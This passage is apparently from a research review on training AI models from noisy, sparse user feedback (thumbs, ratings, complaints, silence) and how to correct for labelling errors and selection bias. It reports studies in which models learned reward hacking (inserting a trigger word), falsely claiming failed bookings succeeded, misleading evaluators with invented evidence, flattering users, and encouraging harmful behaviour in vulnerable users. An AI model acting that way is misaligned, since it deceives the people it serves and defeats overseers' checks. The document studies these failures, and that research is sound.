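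For the version with division, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be without errors. They tested both versions on school mathematics problems with real reward models. They measured the error rates on a fifth of the training problems, which they set aside, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. One reward model accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised the accuracy of a small Llama model, trained without the division, from 52.5% to 59.2%.

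They also applied the linear correction alone to training with the division, using another reward model. In theory this changes nothing, yet the accuracy of a small Qwen model fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. Accuracy therefore probably varies by several points between training runs by chance, and some of the reported gains are smaller than that, such as the 2.3 points for the same Qwen model without the division.

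*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a second correction that avoids dividing by a small number. It multiplies the gradient by ρ⁻ if the checker accepts the answer and by ρ⁻ − 1 if it rejects it. With ρ⁻ = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The checker accepts 80% of correct answers, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers have a negative average weight, so training shifts probability from them to correct answers. Cai and colleagues found this version more stable when errors were frequent.

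The correction needs only one error rate, which is estimated during training by sending a random share of rejected answers to a second checker. A developer could estimate the error rate in users' marks the same way, by having an expert review some of the answers marked "wrong". But the correction relies on the model sampling its answers. If the system always shows its top answer, correct answers gain nothing from their own marks.

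### Error rates that vary with the answer

A single confusion matrix assumes that users are equally likely to mislabel any two answers of the same true quality, which is rarely true. Most people can see that "4 March 1193" is not a cause of death, but they may accept a plausible wrong name.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that how errors vary matters more than the overall error rate. Models can tolerate many random errors. In one study they describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions.

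Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The model learned to include the word because doing so earned more reward than solving the problem. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. User feedback has the same weakness. If users tended to approve any answer that included a date, the system could learn to include dates, and correcting for the average error rate wouldn't remove that incentive.

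Error rates also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker without access to the right answers recognised 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. So a confusion matrix from the first round of a trial may be out of date by the last round.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage method to try to estimate a separate pair of error rates for every answer. It is meant for developers who have many unreliable yes-or-no labels and a few reliable ones, for instance from experts.

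First, a small neural network predicts how likely raters are to reject a given answer if it is good (μ) and to approve it if it is bad (ν). The software uses these rates to convert each unreliable label into an estimate of the true one. It then matches the converted labels with reliable labels on similar questions and answers using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total change. Training adjusts the network to reduce this total.

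Second, the software trains a reward model with a corrected loss. Suppose a rater approved an answer for which μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1. Ordinary training would use the loss for a good answer. The corrected loss is 1.29 times that loss minus 0.29 times the loss for a bad answer. If the two rates are right, the corrected loss, averaged over raters' errors, equals the loss that the true label would have given.

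Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, treating 5% of the original training labels as reliable and adding errors to the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model's predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
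| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| *CleanRM* | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Separate rates helped much more than a single rate. *CleanRM*'s advantage over the best competing method was smaller, and several other methods had a lower average absolute error. Language models trained with *CleanRM*'s reward models also scored higher on safety tests. On one, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 with *CleanRM*, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 with no correction.

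These errors were simulated, with rates that depended on another reward model's predictions, and real users' errors may not follow that pattern. Three labels would also require six error rates per answer instead of two. If 5% of the labels were reliable, a log the size of the nine-round trial's would have only about 90 of them, perhaps ten for partially correct answers. *CleanRM* is a reason to keep a small, carefully checked sample alongside the users' marks, but there is no evidence yet that it works with three-level feedback.

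### Whether noisy feedback is worth using

Some researchers doubt that ordinary users' feedback contains enough information to be worth correcting. The most discouraging result comes from *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), which studied the 148,000 star ratings mentioned earlier. eBay shoppers had rated Spanish translations of product titles from one to five stars, with no instructions on what the stars meant.

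Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05), although the experts hardly agreed with each other either. In one case, shoppers gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66. The shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation system on the ratings and, as a control, on the same ratings shuffled randomly among the translations. The starting system had a BLEU score of 28.38, and training on either set of ratings gave 28.19. Imitating only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.35, but imitating all the translations raised it to 34.47. The improvement came from seeing product titles, and the ratings added nothing to it.

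Shoppers' behaviour was more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the software rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. This raised BLEU to 34.52 and made the system much more likely to use shoppers' own words.

Written feedback has produced mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) found complaints in logged chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on each set of rewrites. Including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions.

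They also found that questions that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the chatbot for complying with harmful requests. Some of the noise came from the software that detected feedback. It found only 36% of the user messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the evaluation is at fault. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect, and had a model revise each answer with or without feedback. They also varied how much the feedback revealed. The table shows how often the revision fixed the error.

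| Feedback given to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row, which is the closest to a "wrong" mark, shows that even a verdict without an explanation helps, especially with a weaker model. Explaining the fix helped about three times as much.

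Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between revisions made with and without the full feedback. For revisions by Gemini 3 Flash where only the one with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose the corrected revision 54.6% of the time, and only 34% of the time when the feedback came from real conversations. It tended to favor improvements in style. Errors that a model couldn't fix alone were also harder for it to detect as a judge. Studies that rely on model judges, including the one by Liu and colleagues, may therefore have underestimated the value of feedback.

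This reply is convincing for the inserted errors, where a human annotator and the automatic check agreed closely on whether a revision had fixed the problem (kappa 0.81). For real conversations the kappa was only 0.24, so the 34% figure is much less certain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models, and feedback that helps a model revise one answer might still be too noisy to improve its answers to other questions.

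Nor does the reply explain the eBay result, because Kreutzer and colleagues measured their system against reference translations and not with a model judge. A more likely explanation is that the shoppers' stars often had little to do with the translation. Users in the 2023 trial could check each answer against a paragraph, and their marks did improve the system. (Even such marks can't correct errors that users are unable to detect.)

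Shuffling the marks would also be a good test for three-level feedback. A developer could train one model on the real marks and another on the same marks shuffled among the answers, then compare the two models on questions with known answers. Shuffling only the "partially correct" and "wrong" marks among themselves would show whether the middle label adds anything. Both tests could use the public marks from the first round of the 2023 trial.

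## Who leaves feedback and who stays silent

Gao and colleagues paid crowdworkers for each question they asked and marked, so almost every answer in the nine-round trial was marked. Users of a released product can ignore the buttons, and most do. Some people give more marks than others, and some topics attract more, whatever the system answers. This affects which questions the system learns most from. Users may also be quicker to mark a bad answer than a good one, which changes the answers the system learns to prefer.

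### How often users respond

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add. Thumbs ratings are more common. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Meta launched in 2022.

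| System | Signal | Share of replies | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Love reaction | 0.1% | – |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% | 2% |
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs up or down | about 4% | 19% |

People respond far more often when asked. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants were told to give feedback on each completed analysis and submitted 96 reports over 111 conversations, but they had agreed to take part in a study.

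A few frequent raters may supply much of a product's feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom about 400 (calculated from the reported percentages) had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Only 5.8% of those 400 did so every time they used ChatGPT.

Users also give feedback in what they type next. In the Google study, a language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, and roughly seven in eight of these were negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports a much higher rate, but it defines feedback more broadly, including rephrased questions and requests for clarification. In its small sample from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 30 of 34 second messages from users contained feedback.

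### Uneven marking across users and questions

If the chance of a mark depends on the user and the question but not on the answer, the average reward of every possible answer to a question shrinks by the same factor. The best answer therefore still has the highest average reward. But a question that gets ten times as many marks has ten times as much influence on the parameters that all questions share. Love reactions, for instance, clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bonded with the AI, so a system trained on them would learn mostly from those topics.

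Uneven marking also misleads developers who use marks to measure quality. Suppose history questions make up 90% of traffic and the system gets 80% of them right, while medical questions make up 10% and it gets 50% right. Overall, 77% of its answers are right. If users are ten times as likely to mark a medical answer as a history answer, only 64% of the marks will be "correct".

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (2026) proposes measuring quality within each topic, then weighting the topics by their share of all traffic. In the example, this gives the right figure of 77%. The method assumes that within a topic, the chance of feedback doesn't depend on whether the answer was good. If users mark wrong medical answers twice as often as right ones, only a third of the medical marks will be "correct", and reweighting the topics won't correct this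 bias.

### Uneven marking across answers

BlenderBot 3 provides a rare measurement of how the response rate depends on message quality. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of liked, disliked and unmarked messages. Combining the crowdworkers' verdicts with the number of messages in each group gives these estimates.

| Crowdworkers' verdict | Liked by the user | Disliked | No mark |
|---|---|---|---|
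| Good | 2.0% | 1.2% | 96.7% |
| Bad | 1.1% | 5.8% | 93.2% |

Users were about twice as likely to leave feedback on a bad message as on a good one. They also disliked many messages that the crowdworkers considered good. As a result, only 48% of the users' ratings were likes, although the crowdworkers judged more than 80% of the messages good.

The bias can also go the other way. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, note that people typically rate films they like and rarely rate films they don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic conversations. If three-level feedback follows that pattern, users will rate partially correct answers least often.

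### What silence does to the reward map

If the training software makes no update when a user stays silent, silence has the same effect as a reward of zero, so the average reward for an answer is its intended reward multiplied by its response rate. The response rates below are invented, but they follow the pattern that users react mostly to clear successes and failures.

| | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong | Middle value, m |
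|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.545 |
| Response rate | 5% | 1% | 10% | |
| Average reward, including silence | 0.05 | 0.005 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| The same after adding 0.2 to each intended reward | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.010 | −0.06 |

Silence therefore lowers the confidence threshold for giving a specific answer from 54.5% to 25%. If the model is 40% sure that Saladin died of "a fever", that answer has an average reward of 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.014. The padded answer, which users would mark partially correct if they marked it at all, averages only 0.005.

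The zero point matters when users may stay silent. In the last row, adding 0.2 to all three rewards makes wrong answers worth more than partially correct ones. Adding a constant b raises an answer's average reward by b times its response rate, so a positive constant favours answers that get more feedback, including wrong ones. If users marked every answer, adding b would raise all the averages equally and change nothing.

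Subtracting a baseline from the rewards of only the marked answers has the same effect as adding a negative constant to those rewards. If 48% of answers are correct, 11% partially correct and 41% wrong, the average reward of the marked answers is about 0.31. Using that as the baseline would raise m from 0.25 to 0.57. This happens to be close to the intended value, but with other response rates it could be far off.

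### Dividing by the response rate

The standard remedy is to divide each reward by the response rate for that kind of answer. A "correct" mark then gives a reward of 1 / 0.05 = 20, a "partially correct" mark 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and a "wrong" mark −0.1 / 0.10 = −1. A partially correct answer receives 50 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.5 as intended. The middle value returns to 0.545, and adding a constant to every reward before the division is harmless, as it is when users mark every answer.

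Like the correction for labelling errors, this makes individual updates noisier. The system would have to show a partially correct answer about 2,500 times, and collect about 25 marks on it, to estimate its average reward with a standard error of 0.1. The largest reward also goes to the label that is probably least reliable. And the method can't correct for a kind of answer that users never mark, because there is no reward to divide.

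Schnabel and colleagues show that using the wrong response rate multiplies the average reward by the true rate divided by the assumed one. If a developer assumes 2% for partially correct answers when the truth is 1%, these answers earn an average of 0.25, and m falls to 0.32. The higher assumed rate also halves the reward for each "partially correct" mark, from 50 to 25, which reduces noise. Schnabel and colleagues note that overestimating small response rates can improve learning for this reason.

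### Why the marks don't reveal the response rate

When the response rate depends on answer quality, the developer can't work out the rate for each quality level from the marks alone. For example, if a system gives 10,000 answers and collects 240 "correct" marks, 11 "partially correct" and 410 "wrong", at least two explanations fit these counts exactly.

| | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
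| Uneven response: share of all answers | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| Uneven response: response rate | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Even response: share of all answers | 36.3% | 1.7% | 62.0% |
| Even response: response rate | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Marks collected in either case | 240 | 11 | 410 |

The rewards need a large correction if the first explanation is right and none if the second is. Even if we collected a million more answers, we still would not know which is right, because we would not know the quality of the answers users left unmarked.

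The log is enough to correct for missing feedback only if the chance that a user responds depends only on things it records, such as the topic or how often the user has left feedback before. Schnabel and colleagues made this assumption in a simulated online shop, where 290 crowdworkers rated coats they had looked at. They estimated the chance of a rating from the shopper's age group, gender, location and interest in fashion, and from features of the coat such as its colour. Using these estimates to weight the ratings lowered the mean squared error of predicted ratings for randomly chosen coats from 1.202 to 1.093.

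### Asking a random sample of users

If the rate depends on quality, the developer needs marks on a random sample of answers. The sample shows how common each level of quality really is, and the response rate follows from Bayes' rule:

P(mark | quality) = P(quality | mark) × P(mark) / P(quality)

In the example, users mark 6.6% of answers, and 1.7% of those marks are "partially correct". If the random sample shows that 11% of all answers are partially correct, the response rate for those answers is 0.017 × 0.066 / 0.11, or about 1%.

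Schnabel and colleagues tested this on Yahoo song ratings. The main dataset had more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users chose themselves, and 5,400 users also rated ten songs picked at random. The researchers used only 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the response rates. On the rest, their method had a mean squared error of 0.989, compared with 1.891 for the same method without the weights. In separate simulations, where the task was to evaluate predictions, weighting never did worse than not weighting, even with poor estimates of the rates.

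This is strong evidence that the bias matters and that a small random sample can remove much of it. But the task was to predict ratings, and noisy weights might do more harm when a policy learns from feedback on its own answers.

For a question-answering system, the sample could come from a pop-up that asks for a mark after a randomly chosen answer. If 200 people respond and 11% of the answers are partially correct, the estimate for that group depends on 22 answers. Within one standard error, the corrected reward for a "partially correct" mark could be from about 40 to 60, and having only 11 voluntary marks adds further uncertainty. Pop-ups also interrupt people, and those who dismiss them may differ from those who respond, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. A developer could pay people to respond or have experts judge the answers, but both cost money, and experts may apply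 different standards from users.

*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) also describes random ratings as costly and scarce. It discusses methods that train mostly on the much larger set of voluntary ratings and use the random ones only to correct the estimated response rates.

A large product may not need the voluntary marks. If it gives a million answers, asks users to mark 1% of them and gets a reply half the time, it will have 5,000 marks, nearly three times as many as in the whole nine-round trial. Training on those alone avoids the weights and the noise they add, and is probably the better choice if most people respond. A small product can't collect enough marks this way and would have to combine requested and voluntary marks.

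### When silence is itself a signal

Silence can carry information if the learner knows a person's habits. A dog trainer who gives treats for correct behaviour and never scolds is telling the dog something by withholding a treat. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, use this example to introduce a model of feedback with three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seems correct, and stays silent with probability μ⁻ after one that seems wrong. This gives

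P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε) × μ⁺ + ε × μ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = ε × μ⁺ + (1 − ε) × μ⁻

If a trainer mostly gives rewards, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the probability of silence is 0.26 after a correct action and 0.74 after a wrong one. A learner that was 50% sure of an action should therefore be only 26% sure after silence. If the trainer only punishes mistakes, silence should make the learner more confident in the action. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

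The experiments come from an earlier paper by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). Volunteers taught a virtual dog to chase rats that approached a field from twelve directions. In 125 of 227 training sessions, they usually rewarded correct moves and stayed silent after wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in 6 they mainly punished mistakes, and in 3 they rarely responded.

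The first study compared three learners. One ignored silence, another treated it as a reward of zero, and the third, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), used the probability model. SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that scored it as zero. But SABL assumed that μ⁺ and μ⁻ were both 0.1, which made silence uninformative for it, so its advantage must have come from how it interpreted explicit feedback.

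The second study, which tested I-SABL, is better evidence about silence. I-SABL estimates each trainer's habits from moves that explicit feedback has already shown to be right or wrong. It learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) describes a later version in which the chance of praise, punishment or silence depends on the action's advantage.

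Silence from chatbot users is much less informative. If they respond to 5% of correct answers, 1% of partially correct ones and 10% of wrong ones, and 48% of all answers are correct, then 48.8% of the unmarked answers are correct. It would take about 43 silences in a row on the same answer to raise the odds of "correct" over "wrong" tenfold. The dog trainers were also watching every move, whereas a silent chatbot user may have left.

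### Four biases in a large product

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict user reactions, including whether a reply would get a thumbs-up. A reply without the reaction counted as a negative example, even if the user had given no feedback at all. The team found four biases.

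Users often reacted late. They tended not to give a thumbs-up when the system asked a clarifying question, but to give it to the concrete answer that followed. The reward model therefore scored clarifying questions low and long answers higher, although the question may have made the good answer possible.

Users also gave many thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and say good night. This trained the reward model to give higher scores to flattery and pleasant farewells.

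The ratio of positive to negative labels differed between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could predict reactions fairly well from the task alone. When training compares several replies to the same message, a bonus for the task cancels out, but a reply could still gain by steering the conversation towards a task that gets a higher share of positive labels.

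Finally, the user's mood carried over from earlier turns. The reward model gave too much weight to whether the user already seemed satisfied and too little to the latest reply.

Nie and colleagues concluded that these biases made the predictions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. They also cite the failure of the twelfth version of their chat model. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, engagement per active user fell 2.9%.

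They now use the predicted reactions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, the best of which become training examples. This is safer because it can only select replies that existing models produce. Thumbs may not have caused the earlier version's failure, since the main reward came from annotators' preferences and Nie and colleagues diagnosed overfitting to user traffic in general. They also measured success by engagement, which is a poor guide to whether factual answers are correct.

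Asking for a mark right after a randomly chosen answer would make late reactions and farewells matter less, because the software would choose when to ask. Mood could still carry over, and users might still judge some tasks more generously than others.

### Learning mainly from complaints

A developer can build the training around complaints instead of correcting for the shortage of praise. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with WildFeedback, a set of about 89,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 had labelled about 12% of the conversations as showing user dissatisfaction and only 5% as showing satisfaction.

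DRIFT turns each complaint into a pair of replies. The rejected reply is the one the user complained about. The model being trained writes the preferred reply after reading the conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. After each round, the updated model writes new preferred replies.

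Wang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of building the pairs. In SPIN, the preferred reply is one that satisfied a user, and the rejected reply is the model's own. In IterDPO, the model writes both replies, and the preferred reply is the one it wrote after reading the complaint. The table shows scores on WildBench after two rounds with about 4,000 examples.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
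|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| IterDPO | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 |

With all roughly 11,000 complaints, DRIFT reached 51.7 and 58.3. The gains were less clear on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judge compares replies. All the methods had started with brief training on 491 conversations in which a revised reply had satisfied the user. Two further rounds of DRIFT raised the smaller model's length-adjusted score from 42.1 to 42.7 and lowered the larger model's from 45.8 to 44.9.

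DRIFT uses no praise after that first step, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often satisfied users stay silent. Each pair compares two replies to the same request, so uneven complaining affects only how often each kind of request appears in training. However, nobody checks the preferred reply. It is probably better than the rejected one when the complaint explains what was wrong, but a "wrong" button gives the model no explanation, and its second attempt at a factual question may be just as wrong as the first. Using "partially correct" answers as the rejected replies would be even riskier, because an unchecked replacement could easily be worse.

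## When users approve of wrong answers

Users in the 2023 trial had the source paragraph beside every answer, so anyone who doubted that Saladin died of "a fever" could check the text. Many products give users nothing to check an answer against. If a customer asks an assistant to book a flight and the booking tool returns an error, the customer sees only the assistant's message, not the error.

Suppose the assistant can reply "the booking failed" or, falsely, "your flight is booked", and the rewards for correct, partially correct and wrong are 1, 0.5 and −0.1. If half of the disappointed users mark the honest reply partially correct and half mark it wrong, it earns 0.2 on average. The false reply earns 1 from everyone who believes it and −0.1 from everyone who finds out before marking it, so training favours it unless more than about 73% of users find out in time. If nobody finds out, the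 false reply earns more under any reward map that ranks "correct" highest. Inverting the confusion matrix doesn't help, because that requires users to mark true and false confirmations differently.

### Evidence that takes too long to check

Users may also approve of wrong answers when the evidence is in front of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right, and could consult the story (about 5,000 tokens on average). In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

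The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

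Training barely changed how often the model was right. Its wrong arguments became more consistent and cited invented evidence that people found more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read but passed the students' simple tests.

The evaluators could express doubt by rating their confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%. On the story questions, they still approved more wrong answers with full confidence after the model was trained. A "partially correct" button would probably not have caught those errors, although Wen and colleagues' payment scheme did discourage evaluators from choosing 50%.

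Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the story experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the story, so it scored arguments without the evidence, much like the customer who can't see whether the booking went through.

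When Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both a newer language model and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text explains only part of the original result.

They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but the evaluators still approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers in the comparison, with the story available. Showing users the evidence therefore works best when they can check it quickly, as they could with a single paragraph.

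### Learning which users to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated the flight-booking problem. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from another language model that played the user. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad marks when the assistant mentioned the error, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

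In another setting, simulated users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably miss this.

Williams and colleagues simulated these users and acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. But any user who can't see the booking system could reward a false confirmation, whatever their personality.

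A follow-up suggests that it is hard to predict which models will learn to exploit users. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three similar settings. Half of the simulated users gave feedback that could reward harmful replies. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and how much more harmfully it treated those users than the others. A correlation of 1 means that this gap always grew with model size, and −1 means that it always shrank.

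| Setting | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General advice on risky behaviour | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more harmful in the other two. When Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice chatbot's instructions to describe it as a therapist, the link between size and harm disappeared. When they also described the users' vulnerabilities openly and removed differences in writing style, the larger models were safer than the smaller ones. It seems the larger models responded better to explicit warnings but were also better at detecting users who wanted validation.

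Harmless replies could also earn approval. In both advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to earn more approval. Training is less likely to settle on a harmful reply if a harmless one earns as much. But one small language model supplied all the feedback, and its ratings agreed poorly with those of a second model.

### Retraining every night on users' reactions

Kongsilp completed 127 simulations of this kind of training, most lasting two weeks and the longest a year. Each day, a small language model (Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge then chooses which attempts are worth learning from. At night, the software trains a small set of added weights so that the model imitates the chosen attempts.

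Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model's purchases match the requests on a fixed set of test tasks. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing the training examples. The user in this experiment knew whether each purchase was right.

| Basis for choosing examples | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 |
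| User's explicit verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| Model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| Model's own judgement after reading the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

The second row most closely resembles a feedback button. Each of those five runs learned from at most seven attempts, none of which failed. Three runs scored between 54 and 61, and the other two stayed between 14 and 19. Models that judged their own work improved quickly in the first week and then declined. Kongsilp continued the version in the fourth row for a year in separate runs, which ended with an average score of 5.

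Later experiments used the reader described earlier, a separate model with no middle score, to interpret what users said. The new simulated users were also more polite. After the shopping model failed to buy a pair of loafers, one user replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me", and left. The reader gave this reply its top score, so the failed attempt became a training example.

Three of the five runs with this reader trained on one to three such attempts on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, because the models had stopped buying anything. Completing a purchase was nearly all that any model learned in this shop, and a few examples of giving up undid it.

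Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the share of failures among the training examples had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the runs that used the true outcome, the correlation weakens to −0.61.

The first night gives better evidence because all the runs start from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with any version of the reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything. These runs had zero to six examples that night, so one bad example could make up most of the training.

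### When even sincere thanks are uninformative

The shoppers knew whether they had received the right product, even when they were too polite to complain. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the simulated customer can't see the database that records whether the agent completed the task. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights, then thanked it and called the result perfect, although the agent hadn't completed the task.

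The reader correctly interpreted such messages as signs of customer satisfaction, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The table shows the share of test tasks completed before and after 30 days of training, averaged over three runs. The models trained only on airline and retail tasks.

| Model and basis for choosing examples | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
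| 1.7B, customer's reaction | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
| 0.6B, customer's reaction | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

The clearest damage was to the larger model's airline score, which fell to 2% after training on customers' reactions but rose to 35% after training on true outcomes. The smaller model did not get worse on the tasks it practised. When the models trained on true outcomes, about three-quarters of the successful examples came from airline tasks, and the models got much worse at telecom, which they never practised.

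The 80% figure partly reflects how weak the models were. The larger model completed only about 23% of the test tasks at the start, so accepting conversations at random would have produced a similar share of failures. If users can't see the outcome and thank every agent equally often, only 10% of the accepted examples would be failures for a system that completes 90% of its tasks. The users' thanks still wouldn't show which examples those were.

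Kongsilp, the study's only author, designed the shop's users, including the polite ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the τ²-bench customer, so that result depends less on Kongsilp's choices, but it comes from very few runs. A few bad examples may also do less harm to larger models. The results are a good reason to check accepted examples early, but they don't show how quickly a commercial system would decline.

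### Love reactions and farewells

In real products, approval can rise while other measures of quality fall. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta AI would receive a Love reaction. They added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They tested two weights for the new reward, with at least a million live prompts for each version.

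| Weight of Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
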